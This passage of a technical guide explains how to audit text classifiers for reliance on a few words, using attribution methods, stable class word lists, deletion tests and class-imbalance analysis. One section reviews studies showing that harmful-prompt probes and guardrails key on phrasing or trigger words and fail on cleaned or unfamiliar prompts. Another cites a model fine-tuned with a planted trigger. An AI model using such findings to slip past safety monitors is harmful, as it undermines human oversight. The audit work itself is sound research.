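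BERT and LSTMs are now old, and the newer tests on language models cover only parts of the design. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They then measured what share of the attribution each method assigned to the trigger. Deleting one word at a time assigned 100%, compared with 67% for sampled Shapley values, 37% for LIME, 14% for KernelSHAP and 4% for Integrated Gradients. On a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, the methods ranked in the same order but none exceeded 8%.

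This agrees with the poor results for Integrated Gradients on BERT. Lee and colleagues suggest that the straight path is the cause, because no real words lie halfway between a blank and "prize". Deletion's success is less surprising, since a single trigger with no substitute is its easiest case.

That test didn't include the gradient norm. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) tested it on artificial tasks where a language model had to infer a rule from examples in its prompt, one of which was especially informative. The gradient norm often beat Integrated Gradients there too, but no method worked reliably across tasks and models.

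Delaunay planted trigger rules in 86 cases, on models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. When either of two triggers was enough, KernelSHAP identified the interacting pair in 89% to 100% of cases using log-odds and in 57% to 82% using probabilities. The two scales did about equally well when both triggers were necessary. These are small artificial tests by one researcher, but they support using log-odds.

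On this evidence, an auditor shouldn't rely on Integrated Gradients alone to find word cues in a transformer. It is safer to run two different kinds of method on a sample of messages and test the words they disagree on by deleting them.

### From single messages to a list for each class

A plain average of attributions over many messages makes a poor list. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, developed a procedure for cleaning it up. They tested it on 38,760 web texts in eight classes, such as how-to pages, discussions and lyrics. The classifier was XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, and the procedure has four steps:

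1. Split the texts at random, train the classifier on about two thirds of them, and classify the rest.
2. For every text that the classifier assigns to the right class, compute Integrated Gradients against a row of placeholder tokens. Add up the numbers for each token and divide by the square root of the sum of the squared token scores, which puts all texts on the same scale. A word made of several tokens gets the highest of their scores.
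3. Keep the 20 highest-scoring words in each text and average each word's scores within the class.
4. Repeat this 100 times with new splits and a new random starting point for the classifier's final layer. Discard words that made the selection in too few runs (the threshold was 70%) or that occur in fewer than five texts.

The final filtering step had the largest effect on the lists. For the class of informational descriptions, the words with the highest averages before filtering included "lollies", "verdant", "forebears" and "gerald", nearly all of which were selected in only one run out of 100. A rare word can get a high average from a single text in which it happens to score highly. "Abstract", which was selected in 98% of runs, ranked 45th. Finding 100 stable words for a class required going down to rank 22,940 on average.

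Some of this instability comes from the network and its attributions. A linear bag-of-words classifier trained on the same splits kept its top words in 92% of runs on average, compared with 74% for XLM-R. An auditor who makes a list from one trained network will therefore probably get a different list after retraining, even if accuracy hardly changes.

Most of the stable words make sense. How-to pages had "recipe", "ingredients" and "tutorial", and discussions had "question", "answer" and "forum". The filter removes noise, but it keeps shortcuts that appear throughout the collection, because they are stable too. The list for lyrics included "lyricsmode", apparently the name of a lyrics website, in 91% of runs. The list for opinion pieces included "monday", "tuesday", "wednesday" and "thursday", each in at least 97% of runs. An auditor would want to know whether the weekdays come from date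 lines.

A ranked list that is stable across splits can still change with the settings. An earlier version of the method, *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021), used the same collection and type of classifier with a lower selection threshold. The two versions share 13 of their top 15 words for discussions, but only four for lyrics ("lyrics", "poem", "truth" and "finally").

Both versions listed no words for the smallest class, 470 texts of spoken language, because none passed the threshold. The 2021 version attributes the classifier's erratic performance on this class partly to its small size. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the lyrics class had only 512 texts and the highest F1 score, 82%. The spoken class averaged 26%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. Since the procedure uses only correct predictions, many runs probably had few spoken texts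 to select words from. The linear classifier did produce a list for this class, including "applause" and "interview", but that list doesn't show which words influenced the neural classifier.

An empty list is therefore no evidence that a class is free of shortcuts. A list made only from correct predictions may also leave out words that cause mistakes. Rönnqvist and colleagues note that the same procedure can run on wrong predictions, and an audit should include both lists.

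Even a stable list can mix subject matter with function words. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in a BERT classifier that assigned Swedish parliamentary speeches to the Moderates or the Social Democrats. The classifier was right 78% of the time, while two people scored 58% and 56% on 100 speeches, so it was evidently using patterns that human readers miss.

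They ran LIME on 2,000 speeches, kept the ten strongest words from each correctly classified one, and used the sign of the score to assign each word to a party. They tried two ways of ordering the words. One divides the sum of a word's LIME scores by the number of times the word occurs in the speeches. This moves function words to the bottom, because they occur everywhere and LIME selects them only occasionally. The top Moderate words were the Swedish terms for "left-wing government", "poverty alleviation" and "benefits dependency", and the last three were words meaning "as" or "one".

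The other way ignores the LIME scores once the words have been chosen. It takes the words' embeddings, trained on general Swedish text, and uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which they differ most. Political terms such as "expenditure area" fell at one end and general words such as "beautiful" at the other. This ordering reflects how people use the words in Swedish and does not measure how strongly they affect the classifier's output. It is therefore useful for sorting a list but not for ranking influence.

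The classifier was right on 88% of the 211 speeches whose ten words leaned toward the political end and on 79% of the other 1,789, though the smaller group may simply contain easier speeches. An audit should list the function words separately rather than discard them, because Liusie and colleagues showed that BERT can learn from them.

### Training a simple model to copy the network

An auditor can use less compute by running the network once on every message and training a bag-of-words model to predict the network's outputs instead of the true labels. The auditor can then rank the bag-of-words model's word weights, as for any simple classifier.

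These weights describe the network only as far as the copy agrees with it, and a high agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose the network and the copy each classify 90% of messages correctly in a two-class task. They can disagree on at most 20% of messages, so they must agree on at least 80% even if they use entirely different words. Agreement on the messages the network gets wrong is more informative, because a copy that had merely learned the task would usually label those messages correctly.

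Words that always occur together, such as the newsgroup header words "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host", cause another problem, because a copy could put its weight on any of them and match the network equally well. Copying the network around one message at a time, as LIME does, is slower, but it helps because randomly deleting words separates the ones that occur together.

ELI5's *TextExplainer*, a tutorial on this local method, shows how to check whether a simple model copies the classifier well, and how that check can fail. By default, the tool makes 5,000 distorted versions of a text, trains a simple model on the classifier's answers, and tests it on further distorted versions. It reports the share of labels on which the two models agree, with more weight on versions close to the original, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart their probabilities are and is zero for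 a perfect match.

For a newsgroup post about kidney stones, the copy matched 98.6% of the labels, with a divergence of 0.02. Removing six of the words it had highlighted, including "kidney", "stones" and "pain", cut the classifier's probability for the medical group from 0.995 to 0.376, so these words influenced the prediction in this case.

The tutorial then uses an artificial classifier that chooses the medical group if the text contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. The copy found "medication" but had no way to represent length. Agreement fell to 79% and the divergence rose to 0.33, from which an auditor would see that something was missing. Adding a feature for odd and even length raised agreement to 100%.

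The more worrying failure involved a classifier that reads fragments of four or five characters. A copy based on whole words still matched 92% of the labels with a divergence of 0.02, and its highlighted words looked plausible. The test couldn't reveal that the copy and the classifier used different features, because the distorted texts had lost only whole words. A copy based on characters matched only 56% of the labels with 5,000 distorted texts and 86% with 50,000.

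Agreement on labels alone can be even less informative. When the tutorial altered at most three characters in each text, agreement rose to 99.9%, but the divergence was 0.71. Nearly all the altered texts still belonged to the medical group, so a copy could match the labels without learning which characters mattered.

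## Measuring reliance on whole messages or a few words

A ranked list shows which words move the score most when they occur, but not how often they occur or how much the rest of the message adds to the score. An auditor needs both of these facts to judge whether a classifier depends on a few words.

### How many messages contain a listed word

Coverage is the share of messages that contain at least one word on the list. In the invented scam corpus, "voucher" has twice the log ratio of "free" but covers only 0.8% of the scam messages, while "free" covers 30%. Together, "prize", "free" and "voucher" cover between 30% and 50.8% of the scams, depending on how often they occur in the same message. At least 492 of the 1,000 scams contain none of the three, so a filter that catches those scams must be using something else.

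High coverage is less informative, because adding "the" to any list would raise its coverage to nearly 100% whether or not the classifier depends on that word.

Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023) warn in *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers* that very few messages contain the top words on lists of influential words, and that a reader may need at least 100 words for good coverage. Their example is a neural network that detects complaints in Yelp reviews, with an F1 score of 0.95. Its strongest complaint words included "misleading", "tasteless" and "miserable". They kept any word with a frequency above 0.01%, so a word found in only four of their 35,000 reviews could qualify.

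Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, used a stricter test than coverage. They trained a linear support vector machine to detect adult content, using 25,706 web pages with 73,730 different words. They then took 100 test pages that it classified as adult and measured how many of the top-ranked words they needed before removing such words from a page could change its class. The list had to include more than 2,000 words before this worked for half of the pages. The word "porn" ranked below 700th, and "xxx" below 10,000th.

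Yet for more than half of the pages, removing fewer than two dozen words was enough. These words differed from page to page, and for some pages they were Spanish. A classifier can therefore depend on a few words in each message but thousands overall, so the auditor also has to measure reliance within single messages.

### How many words make up one score

Suppose the contributions of a message's words to its score are c₁, c₂ and so on. The effective number of words is

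(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)² / (c₁² + c₂² + …).

If *n* words contribute equally, the result is *n*. If one word outweighs all the others, the result is close to 1. Two invented messages with the same score show the difference:

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | one of 3.0, ten of 0.2 | ten of 0.5 |
| Score | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Effective number of words | 25/9.4 = 2.7 | 25/2.5 = 10 |
| Score without the top word | 2.0 | 4.5 |

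If the scores are log-odds, both messages have a spam probability of 99.3%. Removing each message's top word lowers that probability to 88% for A but only to 98.9% for B.

This is an illustrative measure, and no particular value separates good classifiers from bad ones. It counts "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host" as three words, although they come from one header line. It also ignores whether a word raises or lowers the score, so contributions of +3.0, −3.0 and +0.5 give an effective number of 2.3, although deleting only the weakest word brings the score to zero.

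For neural classifiers, errors in the attributions inflate the result. If one word contributes 3.0 and a method wrongly assigns 0.05 to each of 100 others, the effective number is 6.9 when it should be 1. An auditor can still use the measure to compare groups of messages, such as the two classes or the correct and incorrect predictions, as long as the groups have messages of similar length and the auditor uses the same attribution method for both.

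### Removing the top words

A more direct test is to remove the top words from every message and run the trained classifier again. Jalali and colleagues point out that it's hard to say what counts as a large drop in performance, and that the test is more useful for comparing two rankings. The auditor can get a baseline for the drop by removing the same number of randomly chosen words from the same messages. These words should be about as common as the top words, because removing a rare word affects few messages.

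Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran a test of this kind on their guardrail LEG, a program that screens prompts before a language model answers them. LEG uses DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to label each prompt safe or unsafe and to mark the words that justify an "unsafe" label. The researchers masked up to three marked words per prompt, starting with those LEG was most confident about. The table gives F1 scores on the unsafe class for the larger of LEG's two versions.

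| Training collection | Test collection | Full prompt | One word masked | Two masked | Three masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 59.8 | 47.1 |
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 |

The first two rows describe the same trained classifier. Masking three words lowered its score by 10 points on one collection and 35 on the other, so a classifier's reliance on a few words depends on the messages as well as the classifier. Prompt length could be part of the reason, since three words make up a larger share of a short prompt.

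Islam and Surdeanu don't show a control in which random words are masked. Masking can also change the correct answer. "How to make a bomb" is no longer a harmful request without the word "bomb", so even a perfect classifier would change its answer and lose points. The test was meant to check whether LEG uses the words it marks, and the falls in score are good evidence that it does. But they can't show that it uses those words too much. To test for that, an auditor needs edits that don't change the correct label.

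### Finding the smallest removal that changes the class

Martens and Provost define an explanation of a classification as a set of words whose removal from the message changes its class, when removing only some of them would not. To find such a set, they first test deleting each word alone. They keep the deletion that lowers the score most, test deleting each remaining word along with it, and continue in this way until the class changes.

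For a linear model with two classes, they prove that this finds the smallest possible set, because deleting the *k* words with the largest contributions lowers the score at least as much as deleting any other *k* words. The proof assumes that deleting one word doesn't change the values of the others, which isn't true if the software rescales every message to a standard length. For other models the search can miss smaller sets, though a much slower search improved fewer than 1% of their results.

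With a limit of 30 words, the search succeeded for 84% of the pages that the linear model classified as adult, and the smallest sets averaged 15.1 words. Pages wrongly classified as adult needed 9.2 words on average, compared with 15.3 for correctly classified pages. The real difference is probably larger, because the search reached its limit on 24% of the correctly classified pages but only 10% of the wrongly classified ones.

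A page needs fewer removals if its score was only just above the threshold, and false alarms are often borderline cases. An auditor therefore can't conclude from fewer removals alone that false alarms depend on fewer cues. The threshold also affects the counts for the two invented messages. If a filter calls a message spam at scores of 2.5 or more, changing the class takes one removal for A and six for B. If every score above zero counts as spam, it takes eleven removals for A and ten for B, because A's weak words still add up to 2.0. The auditor should report each message's original score next to the number of words removed, and compare only messages with similar scores.

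These small sets also help find bad labels. Several pages that counted as false alarms had sets full of explicit terms, and Martens and Provost concluded that the human labels were probably wrong. Other sets pointed to real classifier errors, such as one page's set, which contained only "searches" and "airline".

### Keeping only the top words

The opposite test deletes everything except the top words. Keeping only the top word leaves a score of 3.0 for message A and 0.5 for message B. The test is especially useful when words can replace each other. In the earlier example, where either "prize" or "winner" was enough to give log-odds of +3, deleting one of them changed nothing. Keeping only "prize" also gives +3, which shows that one word is sufficient even though neither is necessary.

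Before running this test, the auditor should score an empty message. If the classifier labels it spam, almost any fragment will seem sufficient. Even if it doesn't, the result holds only for the fragment as tested. Some formal methods go further and prove that a set of words determines the label whatever the other words are.

### Shuffling the words

Shuffling the words of each message tests whether their order matters. Shuffling can't change the output of a bag-of-words classifier. If it hardly changes a neural classifier's accuracy, the classifier can classify those messages without using word order, but it may still be using every word. Shuffling wouldn't change the output for message A or message B if the words' contributions didn't depend on order.

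A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. The classifier may need the grammar of the whole sentence, or only a two-word phrase such as "not good". The auditor can narrow this down by shuffling the order of the sentences in a message while leaving each one intact. If accuracy stays the same, the classifier needs only information within single sentences. Since one random order may happen to preserve an important phrase, the auditor should average accuracy over several orders.

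### Why mutilated messages can mislead

All these tests give the classifier texts that nobody would write. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) showed that neural classifiers of the time handled such texts badly. It introduced input reduction, which removes the least important words one at a time as long as the prediction stays the same. Often only one or two words were left that made no sense to a human reader, but the model was as confident as it had been with the full text. The results were similar for film reviews and quiz questions.

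The paper attributes this to overconfidence. A classifier has to choose one of its classes, and these models had not learned to lower their confidence when a text belonged to none of them. High confidence on a two-word fragment is therefore weak evidence that the model used only those two words in the full message. The size of the effect may differ in current models, but any classifier without a "none of these" option still has to assign the fragment to one of its classes.

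A large fall after deletion can mislead because the classifier may be reacting to broken text rather than to the loss of a particular word. Comparing the fall with the one caused by random deletions helps, since they break the text too. Results are most convincing when they also hold for natural messages that contain or lack the words.

### Comparing with a bag-of-words baseline

Auditors can avoid using broken text by training a simple bag-of-words classifier on the same messages and comparing its accuracy with the audited classifier's. If the simple classifier is almost as accurate, word counts alone are enough to do well on the test set, so a high score there is no evidence that the audited classifier uses anything more.

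*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for detectors of harmful prompts. The detectors were probes, small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a language model. A probe needs little extra compute because the language model computes the activations anyway. Wang and colleagues trained support vector machines on the activations at the last token of each prompt, using models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The harmful prompts came from seven public collections, and the harmless ones from four collections of ordinary instructions and questions.

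Every probe was more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from its own training collections. Naive Bayes classifiers that counted words and short phrases reached 0.84 to 1.00 on the same splits, and most exceeded 0.95. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes may rely on surface patterns too.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate while relying on different cues. If harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in both meaning and wording, one classifier can use the meaning and the other the wording, and both can be right nearly every time. Where naive Bayes scored only 0.84, the probe must have had some advantage, but it might only have been better weights for the same words.

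Comparing the classifiers' mistakes would be a better check, as it is for a simple model that copies a network, although two classifiers can also share mistakes on prompts that are mislabelled or hard for any classifier. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison, and their test sets were hardly large enough for it. Each contained at most 200 prompts, so a probe with 99.5% accuracy made only one mistake.

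### Prompts from other collections

The probes made many more mistakes on unfamiliar collections. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the harmless collection Alpaca and the harmful collection BeaverTailsEval, scored 99.5% on held-out prompts from those two. It scored 86.0% on Dolly, another harmless collection, but 41.7% on AdvBench and 29.0% on HarmBench, which are both harmful. This part of the study didn't include naive Bayes. The case for shared cues would be much stronger if naive Bayes had missed the same harmful prompts as the probes.

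AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so the low accuracy means the probe called most of them harmless. This has at least two possible causes. The probe may have been unable to tell these prompts from harmless ones, or it may have scored them higher than harmless ones but still below the threshold learned from the training data. AUC can distinguish between these causes, unlike accuracy, because it measures how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

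In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes on 13 collections, holding each one out of training in turn and measuring the AUC on it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC on HarmBench was 81%, and it rose to 91% when they added a short instruction after each prompt telling the model to classify it. These figures suggest that a probe trained on a wider mixture of prompts can rank unfamiliar ones fairly well, though they are not directly comparable with the 29.0% because the measure and the training data differ.

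Better ranking doesn't show what the probe detects either. On the Llama and Gemma models, an instruction to sort prompts into meaningless classes called A and B helped about as much as one that named the classes "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin say they don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. They also cite earlier work by Fomin in which AUC fell by 8 to 16 points when whole collections were held out, and the dataset shortcuts examined did not explain the fall. Poor results on a new collection therefore justify looking for shortcuts but don't prove that shortcuts are the cause.

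### Cleaned and paraphrased prompts

The next experiment in *False Sense of Security* is stronger evidence, because it changes the meaning of the prompts while keeping their form. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts to also change their structure. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

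| Model | Harmful collection | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

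The paper is inconsistent about which answer counts as correct for a cleaned prompt, but its discussion of the results makes sense only if "harmless" is correct. On that reading, the probe on Llama flagged about 79% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as harmful. Across all combinations of models and collections, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts.

These prompts no longer contained the alarming words, so the probes must have been reacting to something else. Wang and colleagues conclude that they were reacting to the "instructional pattern", the typical phrasing of a harmful request. An auditor using a ranked list would probably have missed this if they had looked only for words like "bomb" or had deleted words such as "how" and "to" as stop words.

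Other explanations remain possible. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original word, and was given "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some cleaned prompts were therefore nonsense, and the probes may have flagged them partly because they looked nothing like the sensible requests in Alpaca. Paraphrasing could have fixed the nonsense as well as changed the phrasing. The experiment also lacks an important control, paraphrases of the original harmful prompts. If the probes had also classified those as harmless, the style of GPT-4o's paraphrases would be a better explanation for the recovery.

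Still, the basic failure isn't limited to one type of probe. Two other types of classifier, trained on the activations of Gemma-3-4B, also fell from 99.0% on the original prompts to between 23% and 30% on the cleaned ones. Activations from the first layer, where the network has done little processing, were enough for 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar collections.

Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether prompts were safe. The models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The paper concludes that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. This is plausible, since the models had no training labels from these collections to learn shortcuts from. But the models might have answered correctly from alarming words alone, so asking about the cleaned prompts would have been a better test.

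### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest is a collection of prompts for finding classifiers that overreact to single words. Its safe prompts include questions such as "How to kill a Python process". People wrote these questions in full, so the test avoids the problem of mutilated text.

Wang and colleagues report that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts as harmful, and conclude that the probes also depend on trigger words. They don't say which models or training collections produced which figure, so readers can't tell whether the 80% came from one unusual probe.

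It is also unclear how much the alarming words contribute to the false-alarm rate. "How to kill a Python process" has the same phrasing as many harmful requests, and the probes flagged an even larger share of the cleaned prompts, which had no alarming words. A fairer comparison would use the same questions with the alarming word replaced, such as "How to stop a Python process".

Islam and Surdeanu obtained much better results on XSTest with some versions of LEG. They also tested plain classifiers that used the same networks but weren't trained to mark words. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that each model flagged.

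| Training collection | Plain, smaller | Plain, larger | LEG, smaller | LEG, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 5.6% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| ToxicChat0124 | 12.4% | 12.4% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 38.8% | 33.6% | 40.0% | 22.0% |

The best version had an F1 score of 92.9 on XSTest, which also counts missed harmful prompts, so it didn't achieve its 1.6% by calling everything safe.

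Islam and Surdeanu credit the training in marking words with reducing false alarms, and it did so in four of the six comparisons. Switching the training collection from AEGIS2.0 to WildGuardMix made a larger difference, lowering the false alarm rate by 20 to 34 points, while adding the word training never lowered it by more than 12. This may be because WildGuardMix contains more harmless prompts with alarming words, which an auditor could check by counting such prompts in each collection.

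These results show that a high false-alarm rate on XSTest is avoidable, but they don't contradict the findings about probes. LEG's whole network is trained for the task, while a probe uses activations from a model trained for something else. The versions of LEG trained on AEGIS2.0 also had false-alarm rates of 22% and 40%, which are not far from the lower end of the range for probes.

A low rate also does not show that a classifier takes the whole message into account. A bag-of-words model with a weight of +2.0 for "kill" and −3.0 for "python" would pass "How to kill a Python process" using just those two words. Training a naive Bayes classifier on WildGuardMix and testing it on XSTest would show how close word weights alone can come to LEG's good result.

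## How unequal class sizes distort the lists

In most collections, scams, complaints and harmful prompts are much rarer than ordinary messages. This class imbalance can mislead an auditor who compares the word lists for two classes, since auditors usually assume that both lists rest on similar amounts of data. A sound classifier can then look as if it had a few crude cues for one class and none for the other.

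### When only the starting value changes

In principle, the class ratio shouldn't affect word weights at all. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, write the true log-odds as a sum of two terms. For a scam filter these are

ln(number of scams / number of ordinary messages) + ln(probability of this message among scams / its probability among ordinary messages).

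Only the first term depends on the class ratio. If the second term is a sum of word weights, as logistic regression assumes, training without a penalty on enough data gives the same weights at any ratio. Going from equal classes to 20 ordinary messages per scam lowers only the starting value, by ln 20, or about 3.0.

The predictions still change a lot. A message with log-odds of +1 (a 73% scam probability) falls to −2 (12%). Lowering the filter's log-odds threshold by 3.0 restores all its decisions without changing any weight.

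Attributions measured in probabilities change too. Suppose a message contains one word with a weight of +2 and another with −2, and the starting value is 0. Deleting either word moves the scam probability by 38 percentage points. With a starting value of −3, deleting the first word lowers the probability by 4 points, while deleting the second raises it by 22. A ranking by size would now put the second word far ahead, although the weights and the log-odds attributions are still +2 and −2.

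Real lists depart further from the ideal because of noise, smoothing, penalties and models that don't fit the data.

### The scam corpus at 20 to 1

Suppose an auditor has all 1,000 ordinary messages from the invented corpus but only 50 of the scams. Each message has 20 words, and the informative prior again adds 2,000 imaginary words to each class. The table uses the most likely counts at the same rates as before and shows the equal-class scores in brackets.

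| Word | Scams | Ordinary | Naive Bayes log ratio | Informative-prior score | z-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 10 | 10 | +2.96 (+2.91) | +4.9 (+10.1) | +9.5 (+13.1) |
| free | 15 | 100 | +1.12 (+1.09) | +2.5 (+9.2) | +4.2 (+10.0) |
| meeting | 0 | 150 | −2.06 (−3.23) | −1.6 (−8.7) | −2.7 (−11.6) |

With equal classes, "prize" and "meeting" had z-statistics of similar size. Now only "prize" passes the threshold of about 5, so the data seem to contain a strong cue for scams and none for ordinary mail.

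The share of scams expected by chance, p₀, has fallen from 0.5 to 50/1,050, or 0.048. A word found in *n* messages, all of them scams, therefore has a z of √(20n), while a word found only in *n* ordinary messages has a z of −√(n/20). A word found only in scams passes 5 with two messages, but a word found only in ordinary messages must appear in 500 of them, half the total, to reach −5.

Some of this asymmetry is real. If "meeting" carried no information, about seven of the 50 scams should contain it, and finding none is only moderately surprising. The rest comes from the normal approximation behind the z formula, which works badly for rare events. The chance that two random messages are both scams is 1 in 441, but a z of 6.3 corresponds to a chance of less than one in a billion. Exact binomial probabilities give a z of about 5.7 for "prize" and −3.2 for "meeting". An auditor with a small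 class should use the exact probabilities instead.

When a word occurs in few scams, its log ratio depends heavily on which scams are sampled. "Voucher" appeared in eight of the original 1,000 scams, so a random sample of 50 would not include any of those eight about two times in three. If one of the 50 contains it, its log ratio is +3.65, which puts it above "prize".

Collecting more ordinary mail doesn't help much. The standard error of the log ratio for "free" is 0.11 with equal classes and 0.24 with 50 scams. With a million ordinary messages and the same 50 scams, it would still be 0.22.

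### Smoothing can favour either class

A word found in one ordinary message and no scams has a naive Bayes log ratio of −0.69 when the classes are equal in size, which counts slightly toward ordinary mail. With 50 scams and 1,000 ordinary messages, the ratio is +2.27 toward scam, because adding 1 to each count gives the word a share of 1/52 among the scams but only 2/1,002 among the ordinary messages. At these class sizes, any word that occurs in no scams and at most 18 ordinary messages counts toward scam, so a list of scam words can include words that no scam contains.

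Smoothing in proportion to class size fixes this case. Adding 0.05 to the scam count and 1 to the ordinary count, and twice those amounts to their denominators, brings the log ratio back to −0.69. The informative-prior score also works well here, giving −0.1.

The bias can also favour the larger class. *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers*, by Rennie, Shih and colleagues, sets out to correct this problem. It can happen in the version of naive Bayes that counts occurrences and adds the vocabulary size to the denominator. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the denominators are 11,000 for scams and 30,000 for ordinary mail, so the imaginary occurrences outnumber the real scam words ten to one. "Prize" falls to +1.00, and "free" gets −0.84, which makes it evidence against a scam although it is three times as common in scams.

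Very light smoothing can have a similar effect. Suppose a word occurs in 2% of the messages in both classes, so its true log ratio is zero. There is a 36% chance that none of the 50 scams contains it. If the builder adds only 0.01 to each count, the word scores −4.6 in those samples. Samples where the word is unusually common don't offset this, because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the average score over many samples is about −1.4. With add-one smoothing, the average is about +0.5, toward scam.

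An auditor can check for this bias by scoring a made-up word that occurs in neither class. The score should be near zero, but in this corpus it is +2.96 with the formula that counts messages and +1.00 with the one that counts occurrences.

### Penalties shrink the weights

Under an L2 penalty, a word's weight is the sum of the model's errors on messages containing that word, divided by λ, so the weights of scam words can't be as large when there are fewer scams. Ordinary messages also contribute less because the model already gives them a low scam probability, which makes their errors small.

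The effect can be measured by fitting each word separately, with λ = 10 and the starting value fixed at the logarithm of the class ratio. Changing that ratio from 1:1 to 20:1 shrinks the weight of "prize" from 1.85 to 0.80 and that of "meeting" from −1.77 to −0.46.

An L1 penalty of the same strength removes "prize", "free" and "meeting" from the list. Their errors add up to 9.0, 9.5 and −7.1, all smaller in size than λ. With equal classes, the totals are 95, 100 and −72.5. An auditor could take the empty list to mean that the classifier has learned nothing about scams, when the penalty is just too strong for 50 examples. Retuning λ for the smaller collection will avoid the worst of this problem.

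Glasserman and Li cite a result that both kinds of penalty push the weights to zero as the common class grows without limit. This makes sense when the builder sets the penalty relative to the average loss per message, because the scams' share of that average approaches zero. With the summed loss used here and a fixed λ, an L2 penalty shrinks the weights but not to zero, and an L1 penalty removes only the words whose errors add up to less than λ.

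### What happens at extreme ratios

In *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, Owen (2007) studied what happens to logistic regression without a penalty when the number of rare messages stays fixed and the number of common ones grows without bound. The starting value (the intercept) goes to minus infinity, but under mild conditions the weights approach finite values.

Glasserman and Li give the equation for those values. If *x* is the list of word counts in a message and β·x is the sum of its word weights, the limiting weights satisfy

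(average of x · e^(β·x) over ordinary messages) / (average of e^(β·x) over ordinary messages) = average of x over the scams.

The weights β are the ones that make each word equally common in the scams and the ordinary messages when each ordinary message counts in proportion to e^(β·x).

Only the average of the scams appears in this equation, so the scams affect the limit only through their mean, as Owen notes in a talk abstract. Glasserman and Li prove the same for a wide family of loss functions that behave like logistic regression. But for a linear classifier trained with the exponential loss used by AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, the limit depends on the whole distribution of the scams.

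As a result, the word list eventually stops depending on which words occur together in scams. In two invented collections, half of the scams contain "prize" and half contain "winner". Every scam contains both words or neither in the first collection, and exactly one of them in the second. In both collections, each word occurs independently in 10% of ordinary messages. The table gives the weight of either word in an unpenalised logistic regression with unlimited data.

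| Ordinary messages per scam | Words always together | Words never together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 5.97 |
| 20 | 1.86 | 2.92 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The weights in this example change with the class ratio because a sum of two word weights can't describe either collection correctly, and the ratio determines which compromise fits best. The example has no noise, smoothing or penalty that could cause the change instead. With equal classes, the two collections have very different weights, but at an extreme ratio no one could use the list to tell the collections apart.

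Glasserman and Li interpret the limit as preparation for a worst case. The limiting weights are best for the set of scams that most resembles ordinary mail, out of all possible sets with the observed average. A builder would get the same weights by replacing the real scams with unlimited synthetic ones drawn from that set. These weights make the classifier less likely to label a message a scam, which isn't necessarily an advantage if the real scams are easier to recognise than the worst case.

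Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, found that the variance of the weights around the limit also depends on the rare messages only through their mean. However, their result applies to a fixed set of rare messages, and an auditor with 50 scams has more reason to worry about how the list would change with a different 50.

These results are also hard to apply to a full vocabulary. The main condition is that ordinary messages lie on every side of the scams' average, so for any word, some ordinary messages must contain it more often than the average scam does, and some less often. "Meeting" fails because it never appears in the 50 scams, and no message can contain it fewer than zero times. Without a penalty, its weight would go to minus infinity. Most of the vocabulary will be missing from 50 scams, so the theory covers only fairly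 common words, and the penalty determines the weights of the others.

### Measured effects

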